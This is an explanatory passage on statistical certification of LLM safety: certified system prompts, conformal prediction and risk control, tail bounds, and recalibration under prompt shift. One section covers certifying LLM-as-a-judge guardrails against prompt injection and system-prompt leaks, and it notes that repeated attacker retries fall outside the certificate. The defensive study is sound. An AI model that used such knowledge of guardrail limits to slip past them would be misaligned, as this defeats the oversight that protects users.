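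The prompt with the best average reward, which was not certified, exceeded the toxicity limit on held-out queries, while the best of the certified prompts stayed within it. This difference would have been hard to predict from the wording. The uncertified prompt instructed the chatbot to "provide accurate information, share wisdom, and be friendly", and the certified one instructed it to focus on positivity, knowledge and kindness. Under the uncertified prompt, the reply at the 92.5% quantile of toxicity suggested a way to sabotage a roller coaster, a request the model refused under the certified prompt.

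The certificate doesn't guarantee that refusal, since up to 7.5% of replies may still exceed the limit. The toxicity classifier also scored each reply without the question as input, so a polite reply that complied with a dangerous request could count as harmless.

The correction makes the test only slightly stricter at this sample size. Under a bound on the 92.5% quantile alone, a single prompt could exceed the toxicity limit on about 6.7% of the 3,500 replies and still pass. With 20 prompts, each could exceed it on about 6.3%. The Berk-Jones bound used in the paper is somewhat stricter.

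The experiment used 20 candidate system prompts, but the paper's appendix lists 50 for this task. Correcting for 20 is valid if they were chosen in advance or at random. If their calibration losses influenced the choice, the correction should have been for 50, which would require about 15% more data.

The medical experiment measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between the losses of two randomly chosen patients, divided by twice the mean loss. It is 0 when all patients have the same loss. The Gini coefficient is 0.53 for the clinic's list of 20 losses, two of which came from very bad summaries, and 0.08 for the rival prompt, which has ten losses of 0.15 and ten of 0.21.

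Zollo and colleagues limited the Gini coefficient of the losses to 0.33 and used 500 patients' questions for calibration. The prompt with the best average ROUGE score had losses that were too unequal to certify. The best certified prompt had more equal losses but a lower average score. A limit on inequality needs a second criterion, such as average score, because a prompt that gives every patient a loss of 0.9 has a Gini coefficient of 0.

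Certifying a bound does not make up for a weak model. Llama 2 7B had ROUGE scores of only about 0.15 to 0.20 on two sets of news articles, which correspond to losses of 0.80 to 0.85. The upper bounds, especially those on the tail, were so close to 1 that they were of little use.

### Certifying a guardrail

A guardrail is a filter that reads the inputs or outputs of an AI system and blocks harmful ones. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) turn general-purpose models into guardrails by changing only the system prompt. The model acts as a judge and answers "BLOCK" or "ALLOW". Risk is the share of attacks the judge allows, and utility is the share of benign inputs it allows. They look for the prompt with the highest utility among those with a certified risk of at most α.

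Many guardrails output a numerical score, and developers can make them stricter by moving a threshold. A judge that outputs only one word has no threshold, so the developer has to search for a better prompt.

The simpler method, Certified Prompt Search (CPS), fixes its candidates in advance. It draws 20 overlapping samples from the training data and runs an automatic prompt optimiser on each. It then tests the 20 resulting prompts on separate certification data, using Clopper-Pearson bounds with a total failure probability of at most 10%, or 0.5% per prompt. Among the certified prompts, it picks the one that allowed the most benign certification examples.

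Jawad and colleagues tested the method on two sets of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker inserts to hijack a model. In BIPIA the instructions are hidden in documents, and in the much smaller Deepset they are in the user's message. The certification data contained 903 attacks for BIPIA and 149 for Deepset. For a limit of 10%, this is the largest number of attacks that a certified prompt can miss:

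| Certification data | One prompt (10%) | 20 prompts (0.5% each) |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, 903 attacks | 78 (8.6%) | 67 (7.4%) |
| Deepset, 149 attacks | 9 (6.0%) | 5 (3.4%) |

Deepset's small size is a bigger obstacle than the correction. Even if there were only one candidate prompt, it would have to miss no more than 6.0% of the Deepset attacks.

Jawad and colleagues ran CPS in 12 settings, combining two judges, two data sets and limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. CPS found no certifiable prompt in four settings, three of which had a limit of 10%. The fourth used the judge gpt-5.4-mini on BIPIA with a limit of 20%, and there every prompt in the pool must have missed at least 150 of the 903 attacks (16.6%).

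In that case the pool may well have contained a good enough prompt. With the limit at 30%, CPS chose a prompt from the same pool, and that prompt missed 17% of attacks in the test data. If it also missed 17% of the certification attacks, about 1,200 of them would have been enough to certify it at 20%.

### Learning from the certification data

CPS can't produce a better prompt than those in its pool. The second method, CRISP, starts from one prompt and writes new ones over 20 rounds. In each round, it can rewrite a certified prompt to allow benign inputs that the prompt wrongly blocked, and an uncertified one to catch attacks it missed. The examples CRISP shows to the rewriting model come only from the training data. But the certification data help determine which prompts are certified, and so which ones CRISP rewrites next.

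This feedback would invalidate an ordinary bound. The clinic would face the same problem if it read the worst summaries in its calibration sample, revised its system prompt to fix them and computed a new bound from the same queries. The revised prompt might work much better on those queries than on new ones.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the error can be. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 features of random noise and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They then built a classifier from 500 features whose correlations with the label had the same sign in the training and holdout data and were large enough in both. It scored over 63% on the holdout cases. An ordinary Hoeffding bound, at a 5% failure level, would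 have wrongly guaranteed an accuracy of almost 62%.

The remedy is to limit the information the search receives from the certification data. If CRISP received only a pass or fail for each prompt, someone could in principle run the search on every possible sequence of results before looking at those data, and list every prompt it might submit. With 20 checks, the list would have about a million prompts. The data would affect only which of these prompts the search submits, so a Bonferroni correction for the whole list is valid. Because the amount of data required grows logarithmically with the number of prompts, this correction would need only about three times as much data as one for 20 fixed prompts.

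CRISP uses a more economical procedure called Guess-and-Check, from Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*. CRISP's version treats each new prompt as follows:

1. It computes an upper bound on the risk from the training data. If this is above the limit, it rejects the prompt without looking at the certification data.
2. Otherwise it computes a bound from the certification data. If this is lower than the training bound, it reports the training bound, and the search learns only that the check succeeded.
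3. If the check fails, it reports a rounded estimate from the certification data plus a margin, and records a failure.

After i checks, of which f failed, the failure level for the next check is

β = δ · cᵢ · c_f / ν, where cⱼ = 6 / (π²(j + 1)²).

Here ν is the number of ways to arrange f failures among i checks, multiplied by the number of rounded values each failure could have revealed. Jawad and colleagues prove that these levels sum to at most δ over all possible histories. While every check succeeds, there is one possible history and ν is 1. Each failure makes the later levels much smaller, and the procedure may eventually have to stop.

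In one experiment by Rogers and colleagues with 30,000 data points, only 4 of 40,000 checks failed. But their method needed about 2,000 data points before it did better than using fresh data for each question. CRISP has fewer certification attacks than that threshold, although it also involves far fewer questions.

CRISP can learn from the data, but its certificates must be stricter as a result. A prompt must always pass on the training data, which are only a third as large as the certification data. Deepset has 58 training attacks. By the formula above, with δ and the limit both at 10%, the first prompt checked can miss at most one of them, and the next three can miss none. After four checks, even a prompt that catches all 58 has an upper bound of 10.6%, so CRISP can't certify any more prompts. On BIPIA, which has 301 training attacks, a prompt can miss about 6.6% of them at the first check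 but only about 4% at the twentieth.

### Missed attacks and blocked users

CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all 12 settings. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of test attacks that the judge missed, and the second is the share of benign test inputs that it allowed:

| Judge | Limit | BIPIA, CPS | BIPIA, CRISP | Deepset, CPS | Deepset, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 10% | 6% / 84% | 2% / 58% | none | 2% / 83% |
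| gpt-4o-mini | 20% | 12% / 86% | 11% / 86% | 5% / 97% | 13% / 95% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 30% | 25% / 88% | 20% / 86% | 16% / 96% | 11% / 96% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | none | 1% / 78% | none | 4% / 94% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 20% | none | 14% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 5% / 99% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% | 15% / 100% | 9% / 100% |

The strictest limit leads to the most blocked benign inputs. On BIPIA with a limit of 10%, CRISP's prompts blocked 42% of benign inputs for gpt-4o-mini and 22% for gpt-5.4-mini. With a limit of 20%, they blocked 14% and 15%. CRISP's simple starting prompt blocked only 10% and 7%, but it missed 60% and 38% of attacks.

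CRISP's advantage is that it finds a certifiable prompt when CPS can't. In the eight settings where both methods succeeded, CPS allowed more benign inputs than CRISP in three, the same share in four and fewer in one. The largest difference was on BIPIA with gpt-4o-mini and a 10% limit on missed attacks, where CPS blocked 16% of benign inputs and CRISP blocked 42%. CRISP's stricter test probably explains part of this gap, because its prompt missed only 2% of attacks, far below the limit.

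Requiring a certificate doesn't always make a guardrail worse. ProTeGi, an optimiser that doesn't account for the limit, produced a prompt for gpt-5.4-mini that missed 15% of BIPIA attacks and allowed 78% of benign inputs. CRISP's prompt for the 20% limit missed fewer attacks and allowed more benign inputs.

The results were less favourable when the judge had to detect replies that leaked a confidential system prompt. With a limit of 30%, CRISP missed 8% of leaks and allowed 60% of harmless replies. MIPROv2, another optimiser that provides no certificate, missed 6% and allowed 65%. The test set was so small that these differences amount to only one leak and two harmless replies.

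Most of CRISP's progress comes early. In a separate run on BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini and a limit of 20%, the starting prompt failed certification. The first rewrite passed and allowed 50% of benign test inputs. The best certified prompt allowed 82% after five rounds and 83% after ten, and another 30 rounds brought no further improvement.

The guarantee for benign users is much weaker than the one for attacks. It only limits how far the chosen prompt's true utility can fall below the highest among the certified prompts. If we allow a further 10% chance of failure, this gap is at most about 12 percentage points for CRISP on BIPIA and 23 on Deepset.

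The certificate applies to single inputs from the sampled population, so it doesn't cover attackers who keep retrying until one attempt gets through.

### What held-out tests can show

Jawad and colleagues report 24 certified prompts, including those for two tasks in which the judge screens outputs. All 24 stayed within their limits on test data that neither the search nor the certification had used. Because the data were split at random, the test data come from the same population as the certification data. The test can therefore reveal a mistake in the calculation or a leak between the data sets, but it can't show what happens when attackers change their methods. The same is true of the experiments by Zollo and colleagues, except for one on shifted queries.

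A single split is also weak evidence about the failure level. A valid procedure with δ = 10% would pass a single test at least 90% of the time, but a faulty procedure that breaks its limit 30% of the time would still pass 70% of the time. It takes 29 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a procedure fails less than 10% of the time, and 59 to show that it fails less than 5% of the time. The 24 results aren't 24 independent trials, because the experiments split each data set only once and CPS reused the same pools at different limits.

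Small test sets add more uncertainty. Deepset's contains only 55 attacks, so a prompt that truly misses 12% of attacks has about a one-in-three chance of missing five or fewer and so appearing to meet a 10% limit.

Jawad and colleagues therefore also ran CRISP on 50 random splits of BIPIA, with gpt-4o-mini as the judge and ten rounds of rewriting. With a limit of 20%, CRISP found no certifiable prompt in one split, and its prompts met the limit in the other 49. With a limit of 30%, its prompts met the limit in all 50. If the splits were independent, 50 successes would imply a failure rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence.

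The splits are not independent samples of attacks, however. Each used 600 of the same 1,500 attacks, so two splits shared 240 on average. If those 1,500 attacks are unrepresentative, every split has the same problem.

The certified prompts also missed far fewer test attacks than their limits allowed, averaging 9% when the limit was 20% and 15% when it was 30%. With margins this large, a modest error in the correction for adaptive search could easily have gone unnoticed.

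Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their bounds more stringently in an image classification experiment. They used 1,000 random splits and allowed a failure rate of 10%, and one of their procedures broke its limits in 10% of the splits. Because that procedure failed as often as allowed, even a small error in the method would probably have pushed its failure rate above 10%.

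## Conformal calibration, and what happens when prompts change

A certified system prompt comes with a limit on how much of a whole population of queries can go badly. Conformal prediction gives a limit for a single query, the next one to arrive. Suppose the clinic has scored 99 summaries and wants a limit that the next loss will exceed with a probability of at most 5%. It sorts the 99 losses and takes the 95th smallest. For n losses and a permitted miss rate α, the rank is

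⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Statisticians call this split conformal prediction, because the calibration data are separate from the data behind the system itself.

The next loss is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 losses, counting from the smallest, by the same symmetry as in the 1/(n + 1) rule for record lows. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the old losses only if its rank is from 96 to 100, which has probability 5/100. Ties can only lower this probability.

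For the clinic's earlier list of 20 losses, the formula gives rank 20, which is the largest loss, 0.90. The clinic can state that the next loss will be at most 0.90 with a probability of at least 95%. This conformal statement is weaker than a bound on the 95% quantile, so it needs only 19 queries, whereas the clinic needed 59 before its largest loss could bound that quantile.

### An average over calibration samples

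The 5% in a conformal statement accounts for both the chance of an unrepresentative calibration sample and the chance of a difficult next query. If many clinics with the same traffic each scored 99 queries to set a limit, the share of future queries above the limit would average 5% across clinics. But the share would be more than 5% at about 44% of the clinics, and at least 9% at one in twenty. If a clinic keeps the same limit for a year, its share stays the same all year, even if it is above 5%.

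To be 95% confident about its own limit, the clinic has to take a higher loss from the same list:

| | Conformal limit | High-confidence limit (δ = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the 99 losses | 95th smallest | 98th smallest |
| Average share of traffic above the limit | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that this share is more than 5% | 44% | 4% |
| Fewest queries that give any limit | 19 | 59 |

More data narrows the gap. The share of traffic above the conformal limit has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points with 99 losses and 0.7 with 999.

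*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) calibrates when a model should withhold its answer and has a conformal guarantee. The paper cautions that the error rate in a test can exceed α without contradicting the theorem, because the theorem applies to the average over calibration samples.

### Conformal risk control

Split conformal prediction limits how often a loss is too large. Conformal risk control extends this to limit the average loss of a system with an adjustable setting λ. As *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) explains, the losses must have a known maximum B, and raising λ must never raise the loss on any prompt. At the clinic, λ could be the confidence the software requires before it shows a summary to the doctor, and a withheld summary would have a loss of 0.

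The clinic picks the smallest λ for which

(sum of the n calibration losses at λ + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next query is then at most α. With 99 calibration queries, a maximum loss of 1 and α = 0.10, the calibration losses at the chosen setting can total at most 9.

The extra B stands in for the unknown loss on the next query. If the clinic knew that loss, it could choose the smallest λ at which all 100 losses average at most 0.10. Since each of the 100 queries is equally likely to be the next one, the expected loss on the next query at that λ would be at most 0.10. The clinic instead assumes the worst possible loss, so it chooses a λ at least as high. Raising λ never raises a loss, so the expected loss is still at most 0.10.

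The average loss can be low even when many of the visible summaries are bad. If the software shows only 10% of its summaries and half of those are useless, the average loss is 0.05. Many developers would rather limit the average loss among the summaries that users see. But that average can rise as λ rises, because a stricter threshold may remove good summaries before bad ones, so the proof no longer applies.

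Some papers use the name "conformal risk control" for methods that handle this case with a high-confidence test. For example, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper-Pearson bounds. Readers therefore have to check which of the two guarantees a paper offers.

No calibration method can avoid withholding answers if the model is too weak. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that a model with an average loss of μ must withhold at least a share

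(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

of its answers to bring the average loss of the rest down to α. The best case is that every withheld answer had a loss of 1. The clinic's model, with an average loss of 0.17, would have to withhold at least 7.8% of its summaries to meet a limit of 0.10. In one of Kotte's tasks, finding the names of people and places in news text, a 72-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 0.24 and would have to withhold at least 15.6%.

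### Calibrating the tail of human ratings

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, limit the CVaR of harm instead of its average. They assume that human ratings are the true measure of harm but are too expensive to collect for every reply, while automatic scores are cheap and may disagree with people. Their method calibrates a cut-off on the automatic score so that the tail of the human ratings stays below a limit α:

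1. Sample many replies to each calibration prompt and have people rate them all.
2. For each possible cut-off, keep the replies with an automatic score below it. Record the worst human rating among them, or 0 if none are left.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts.
4. Choose the highest cut-off for which the bound is at most α, there and at every lower cut-off.

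Once deployed, the system samples replies until one scores below the cut-off. It should stop after the number of tries allowed in calibration, because calibration counts a prompt with no acceptable reply as a harmless refusal.

Raising the cut-off can only add replies, so the worst rating cannot go down. The method requires this monotonicity. The limit holds even if the automatic score has little to do with the human ratings, but the cut-off then becomes very strict and the system rejects most of its replies.

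Chen and colleagues promise finite-sample guarantees in their introduction, but the theorem for their main method is asymptotic. It shows that the probability that the CVaR is within its limit approaches a value of at least 1 − δ as the number of calibration prompts grows, but it doesn't bound that probability for any particular number of prompts. They also describe versions based on the DKW inequality and the Berk-Jones bound, which hold for finite samples but are more conservative.

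The difference matters most when bad replies are rare. Suppose all 1,000 calibration losses are very close to 0. The main method, which is asymptotic, estimates its margin from the spread of the sample, so it would give a CVaR bound close to 0. A distribution-free method with a 5% failure level could not give a bound below about 0.30 for the worst 1%, even after 1,000 perfect replies. The asymptotic bound is tighter because it assumes that the sample already shows what the tail looks like.

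In the experiments, Llama 2 7B wrote 40 replies to each of 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing toxicity. Chen and colleagues used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. All three versions kept the average CVaR on the test prompts below the limit. The asymptotic version came closest to the limit and so rejected the fewest replies. Chen and colleagues repeated the split 15 times for two of the versions and three times for Berk-Jones. They report averages over the repeats, so readers can't tell how often a single calibration broke its limit.

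The "human" ratings of these replies came from a toxicity classifier called Detoxify, not from people. The automatic scores came from copies of Detoxify that Chen and colleagues had retrained on biased data. The experiment therefore shows that the method can correct one classifier to match another. It doesn't test the method with human raters, who disagree with each other and change their standards over time.

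### How many outputs before an unsafe one

A model that answers a prompt safely once may give an unsafe answer if the same prompt is sampled many times. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues, 2025) defines "time-to-unsafe-sampling" as the number of outputs up to and including the first unsafe one. If each output is independently unsafe with probability 0.001, this number is 1,000 on average. But there is about a 10% chance that an unsafe output appears within the first 106, so someone who wants to be 90% sure of seeing only safe outputs should stop at 105.

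The probability of an unsafe output differs between prompts, and measuring it directly may take millions of outputs. Davidov and colleagues borrow from survival analysis, the branch of statistics used for medical trials that end while some patients are still alive. They first train a model to predict, from the text of a prompt, how many outputs are likely to be drawn before one is unsafe. They then calibrate the predictions on new prompts. They choose at random which of these to test, with some more likely to be chosen than others, and draw as many outputs for each chosen prompt as its prediction requires. They give more weight to tested prompts that had a low chance of selection, to make up for similar prompts that they skipped.

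The result is a separate number for each prompt, such as "at least 105 outputs". The guarantee is about the average over prompts. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the share of new prompts whose first unsafe output comes no earlier than predicted is at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) ÷ m),

where m is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest weight that any of them can have. In the main experiment on RealToxicityPrompts, m was about 19,900, γ was 2 and the target was 90%. At δ = 5%, the theorem then guarantees 85.6%. The measured share stayed close to 90% for the small model that they tested, Llama 3.2 1B.

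A developer might use these numbers to send risky prompts to a stricter filter and let the others through. Davidov and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't cover this use. Among the prompts with the highest predicted numbers, far more than 10% of the predictions could be too high, as long as errors among the other prompts are rare enough to keep the overall rate within 10%. They also note that attackers, who choose their prompts to cause failures, break the assumption of independent draws.

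### Easy prompts and hard prompts

An average over prompts can hide very uneven protection. Suppose 80% of the clinic's queries are easy and 20% are hard, and one limit applies to both. If 1% of easy queries and 21% of hard ones exceed the limit, the overall rate is exactly the 5% the clinic asked for, but the hard queries exceed the limit at more than four times that rate.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a paper on language models that call software tools, points out that under an overall risk limit of α, a group with share p of the traffic can have a risk as high as α/p, which grows as the group gets rarer. With an overall limit of 5%, the model could fail on every query from a group that makes up 5% of the traffic.

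Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, try to make protection more even across easy and hard prompts. A model writes several candidate answers, a verifier scores them, and the system returns every candidate whose score passes a threshold. A prompt counts as covered if at least one returned answer is correct. Ordinary conformal calibration uses the same threshold for every prompt. Their method, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), learns a looser threshold for harder prompts, judging difficulty from features such as the candidates' average verifier score. CFC fits the threshold to the calibration prompts and the new prompt together, so that they remain exchangeable.

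They compared three approaches: a single threshold, a learned threshold without the conformal correction, and CFC-PAC, a variant of CFC with an extra safety margin. These are the shares of prompts covered:

| Data | Target | Single threshold, all prompts | Single threshold, worst group | Learned threshold, worst group | CFC-PAC, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 90% | 90.2% | 57.4% | 84.3% | 89.1% |
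| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 75% | 74.9% | 56.7% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Flickr8k (image captions) | 97% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 94.5% | 95.2% |

In every row, the single threshold came close to its target on average but fell 12 to 33 points short in the worst group. CFC-PAC removed most of that shortfall, though its worst group was still below the target each time. On the synthetic data, the remaining shortfall is probably noise. If each of the ten groups had 1,000 test prompts and a true coverage of exactly 90%, the lowest of the ten measured values would average about 88.5%. The six-point gap on GSM8K is harder to explain as noise.

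Ye and colleagues credit the conformal correction for the improvement, but on the real data the learned threshold alone did nearly as well. On GSM8K, CFC-PAC returned an average of 4.6 of the five candidate answers, so the user would still have to work out which was right. A simple baseline that returned one answer per question covered 96.4% of all prompts and 86.5% of the worst group.

CFC's theorem gives a guarantee for averages over prompts weighted by a non-negative function of the chosen features. If the features mark which group a prompt belongs to, the guarantee holds for each group. If they are a difficulty score and its square, as on GSM8K and Flickr8k, it holds for smooth weightings of difficulty but not for any particular difficulty level. CFC-PAC adds a margin to give high confidence that the guarantee holds for the calibration sample actually used, but only for the average over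 all prompts.

No distribution-free method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual prompt and still be useful. Ye and colleagues cite proofs of this by Vladimir Vovk and by Rina Foygel Barber and others. The reasoning resembles the proof that no sample bounds the true worst case. If the calibration sample almost certainly doesn't contain a particular message, a method that works for every population must return the useless limit 1 for that message with probability at least 1 − α. This applies to nearly all patient messages, because almost every one is unique. A method that returns sets of answers would have to include every possible answer with the same probability.

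Guarantees for a few large groups are possible, because each group can have its own calibration sample. Salem and colleagues arrange groups in a tree, such as subjects divided by difficulty, and calibrate a threshold for each with a Bonferroni correction. When the mix of groups changed moderately, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded a 10% limit in up to 47% of their trials. With separate thresholds, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials on ARC-Challenge. However, separate thresholds also lowered the share of questions the models answered by 22 to 37 percentage points.

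Small groups are a problem for this approach. If the clinic divides a failure level of 5% among five groups, it needs at least 44 answers from a group, all error-free, to certify that the group's error rate is below 10%. Splitting the groups further to protect rarer patients soon leaves too few queries in each.

### When the mix of prompts changes

All these guarantees assume that new prompts come from the same population as the calibration sample. If they don't, the increase in expected loss is usually bounded using the total variation distance between the two populations, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of prompts. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* proves that, for a fixed threshold and losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss rises by at most this distance. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* has a similar result, which also requires the model's decoding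 method and the checker to stay the same.

Suppose the clinic has an error rate of 5%, and then a tenth of its traffic becomes questions about a drug that never appeared in the old log. The distance is 0.10, so the new error rate is at most 15%. In practice the clinic would have to estimate the distance, which is hard because two small samples of free text can look very different even if they come from the same population.

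Zollo and colleagues instead correct for the change by reweighting the old queries. This requires scored queries from the old population and unscored queries from the new one. Each old query's weight is its probability in the new population divided by its probability in the old one.

Suppose queries about heat exhaustion rise from 5% of the clinic's traffic to 25%. Each of these queries has a weight of 5, and each other query has a weight of 0.79. The clinic keeps each old query with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. From 1,000 old queries, it keeps all 50 about heat exhaustion and roughly 150 of the other 950, so about a quarter of the queries it keeps are about heat exhaustion. It can then compute its bounds as before, but from roughly 200 queries instead of 1,000.

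Real prompts don't fall into just two types, so the method trains a classifier to distinguish old queries from new ones and derives an interval for each weight. It then loosens the final bound to allow for errors in the weights. The procedure can fail if either the interval or the bound fails, so its failure level is the sum of their failure levels.

The correction assumes that the old and new populations overlap, because if nobody asked about heat exhaustion in the old log, there is nothing to reweight. It also assumes that the losses for a given query have the same distribution as before, which may not be true if the provider updates the model or the doctors start to expect something different from a summary. The intervals need further assumptions, since they have to hold for every possible query, including those in neither sample.

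Zollo and colleagues tested the method on a chatbot with 40,000 scored queries from ordinary conversations and 38,961 queries that people had written to provoke harmful replies. They treated the second set as unscored and bounded the median toxicity of the replies to it, with a total failure level of 10%:

| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound from ordinary queries, without correction | 0.00078 |
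| Bound after reweighting | 0.01541 |
| Observed on held-out hostile queries | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound was too low, but only by 0.00005. The reweighted bound held but was about 19 times the observed value. It was still low enough to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1, but an equally loose bound on a larger loss would be worthless.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the worst replies. Half of all replies can be more toxic than the median, so a chatbot could give dangerous answers to 40% of hostile queries and still have a median toxicity close to 0. Reweighting a bound on the 99% quantile would be harder, because it requires many more queries and the method discards most of those unlike the new population.

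### Updating the threshold during use

If the clinic can score each summary after the doctor has used it, it can adjust its limit as it goes. The standard online update keeps a running miss rate αₜ, which it uses to choose the limit for query t from recent losses. After each query it sets

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the loss exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers αₜ and so raises the next limit, and each query without a miss lets the limit drift down again.

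Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, add weights to this scheme. Their method gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one and falls back on the most recent prompts when nothing similar is available. They prove that, for any sequence of prompts and any choice of weights, the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) ÷ (Tγ).

With a target of 10%, a step size of 0.02 and 2,300 prompts, this is 2 percentage points. The proof needs no assumption about the prompts because it only adds up the updates.

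The guarantee is correspondingly weak. A rule that ignored the prompts and set an unreachable limit nine times out of ten, and an impossibly low one the tenth time, would also miss 10% of the time. What matters to users is how high the limits are and how many misses come in a row after a change. Opoku and Banahene therefore measured misses in the 150 steps after each change in an artificial stream of prompts, averaged over five kinds of stream:

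| Method | Misses overall | Misses just after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit from the first prompts | 66.6% | 80.2% |
| Limit from recent prompts, no update of αₜ | 14.6% | 31.1% |
| Short window of recent prompts, with update | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the update | 12.1% | 21.4% |

Almost all the benefit came from the update. Adding the similarity weights to a short window of recent prompts didn't help, and DtACI, an existing method that combines several step sizes, missed only 7.9% of the time after a change. Opoku and Banahene report these results and recommend their own method mainly to people who don't know which window length to use.

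The results were similar on replies from small language models. When prompts from RealToxicityPrompts arrived in blocks of differing toxicity, a fixed limit had a miss rate of 14.4% after a change, compared with 9.5% for PromptShift-CRC. On MMLU, even the fixed limit met its target, because the model was so often confidently wrong that the limit was close to 1 for every subject. A system that intervened whenever the limit was above 0.5 would have intervened on at least 99.9% of the questions.

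They also tested whether unfamiliar prompts have higher miss rates. On RealToxicityPrompts with GPT-2, the 10% of steps with the least familiar prompts had a miss rate 4.4 percentage points lower than the rest. A clinic that monitored only how unusual its queries were could therefore overlook the queries with higher miss rates.

Online updating requires feedback instead of assumptions about the new prompts. It needs the loss of every reply soon after the reply is generated, including replies that the system withheld. Few patients or doctors would rate every summary, and those who did might not be typical.

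### Moving a threshold to another task

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested what happens when nobody corrects for a change. The models stated their confidence along with each answer, and the system accepted the answer only if the confidence passed a threshold. Shen chose thresholds on ARC-Challenge, with an error limit of 20%, and reused them on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions:

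| Model | Certified on ARC at 20% | TruthfulQA questions answered | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | No | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | No | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | No | 14.4% | 50.6% |

Every model exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The two largest excesses, about 30 points each, came from models that were never certified on ARC, so they aren't failures of a certified threshold. The two certified models exceeded the limit by 1.3 and 10.8 points.

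Four of the five thresholds let through nearly every answer, so the error rates are close to what they would be with no threshold. Small models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right. Rescaling the confidence scores separately for each task brought Gemma3-12B's error rate to within one percentage point of the limit, but Llama3.1-8B's was still almost 30 points above it because its confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

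Kotte found the same with thresholds for a 10% limit, which failed on 14 of 16 moves between data sets. Online updating also failed on 14, at all seven step sizes Kotte tried, though it helped when the change was gradual. The update rule may partly explain these failures. As printed in the paper, it lowers the required confidence after an error, but a system that answers only when confidence is high enough should raise it. A monitor with access to the loss on every prompt did better, in that it certified none of the 16 moves.

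When prompts change, the most dependable remedy is to recalibrate on scored prompts from the new population. Salem and colleagues report that this can restore their guarantees. Recalibration requires new labels but no overlap with the old prompts, and the new guarantee holds only until the prompts change again.

None of these experiments used live user traffic, and no published test of the corrections seems to have done so. Opoku and Banahene reordered benchmark questions, Shen and Kotte moved between benchmarks, and Zollo and colleagues used two existing collections of queries. In each case the researchers already knew the loss for every test prompt and when the population had changed, but a clinic would usually know neither.

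## Forecasts that assume a shape for the tail

Suppose the clinic measures, for each of 1,000 random queries, the chance that a summary leaves out a drug allergy, and the highest is 1%. With 95% confidence, at most 0.30% of its traffic has a chance above 1%. That could still be about 300 of the next 100,000 queries, and the bound doesn't limit how high the chance is for those queries. To forecast the highest chance among them, the clinic has to assume something about the shape of the tail, and the forecast may be wrong if the assumption is.

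Evaluators also use such assumptions on a smaller scale, to fill in missing results for a fixed list of prompts.

### Filling in a grid of templates and questions

Running 100 templates on 100 questions takes 10,000 replies. PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues designed to avoid most of this cost, runs a small share of the grid and predicts the rest with a logistic model:

P(template i gets question j right) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).

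Here θᵢ measures how good the template is and βⱼ measures how hard the question is. The simplest version, known in educational testing as the Rasch model, gives every template and every question its own number. Other versions compute θᵢ from features of the template, such as its colons and line breaks or a numerical representation of its text, so that results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones. PromptEval estimates each template's accuracy by combining its observed results with the predicted probabilities for the questions it skipped, and computes the quantiles from the 100 estimates.

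Plain averages estimate the tail poorly with so little data. With 200 replies spread evenly over 100 templates, each template gets two questions, so its average accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If every template were truly 70% accurate, about nine would get both questions wrong, and the estimated 5% quantile would usually be 0% instead of 70%.

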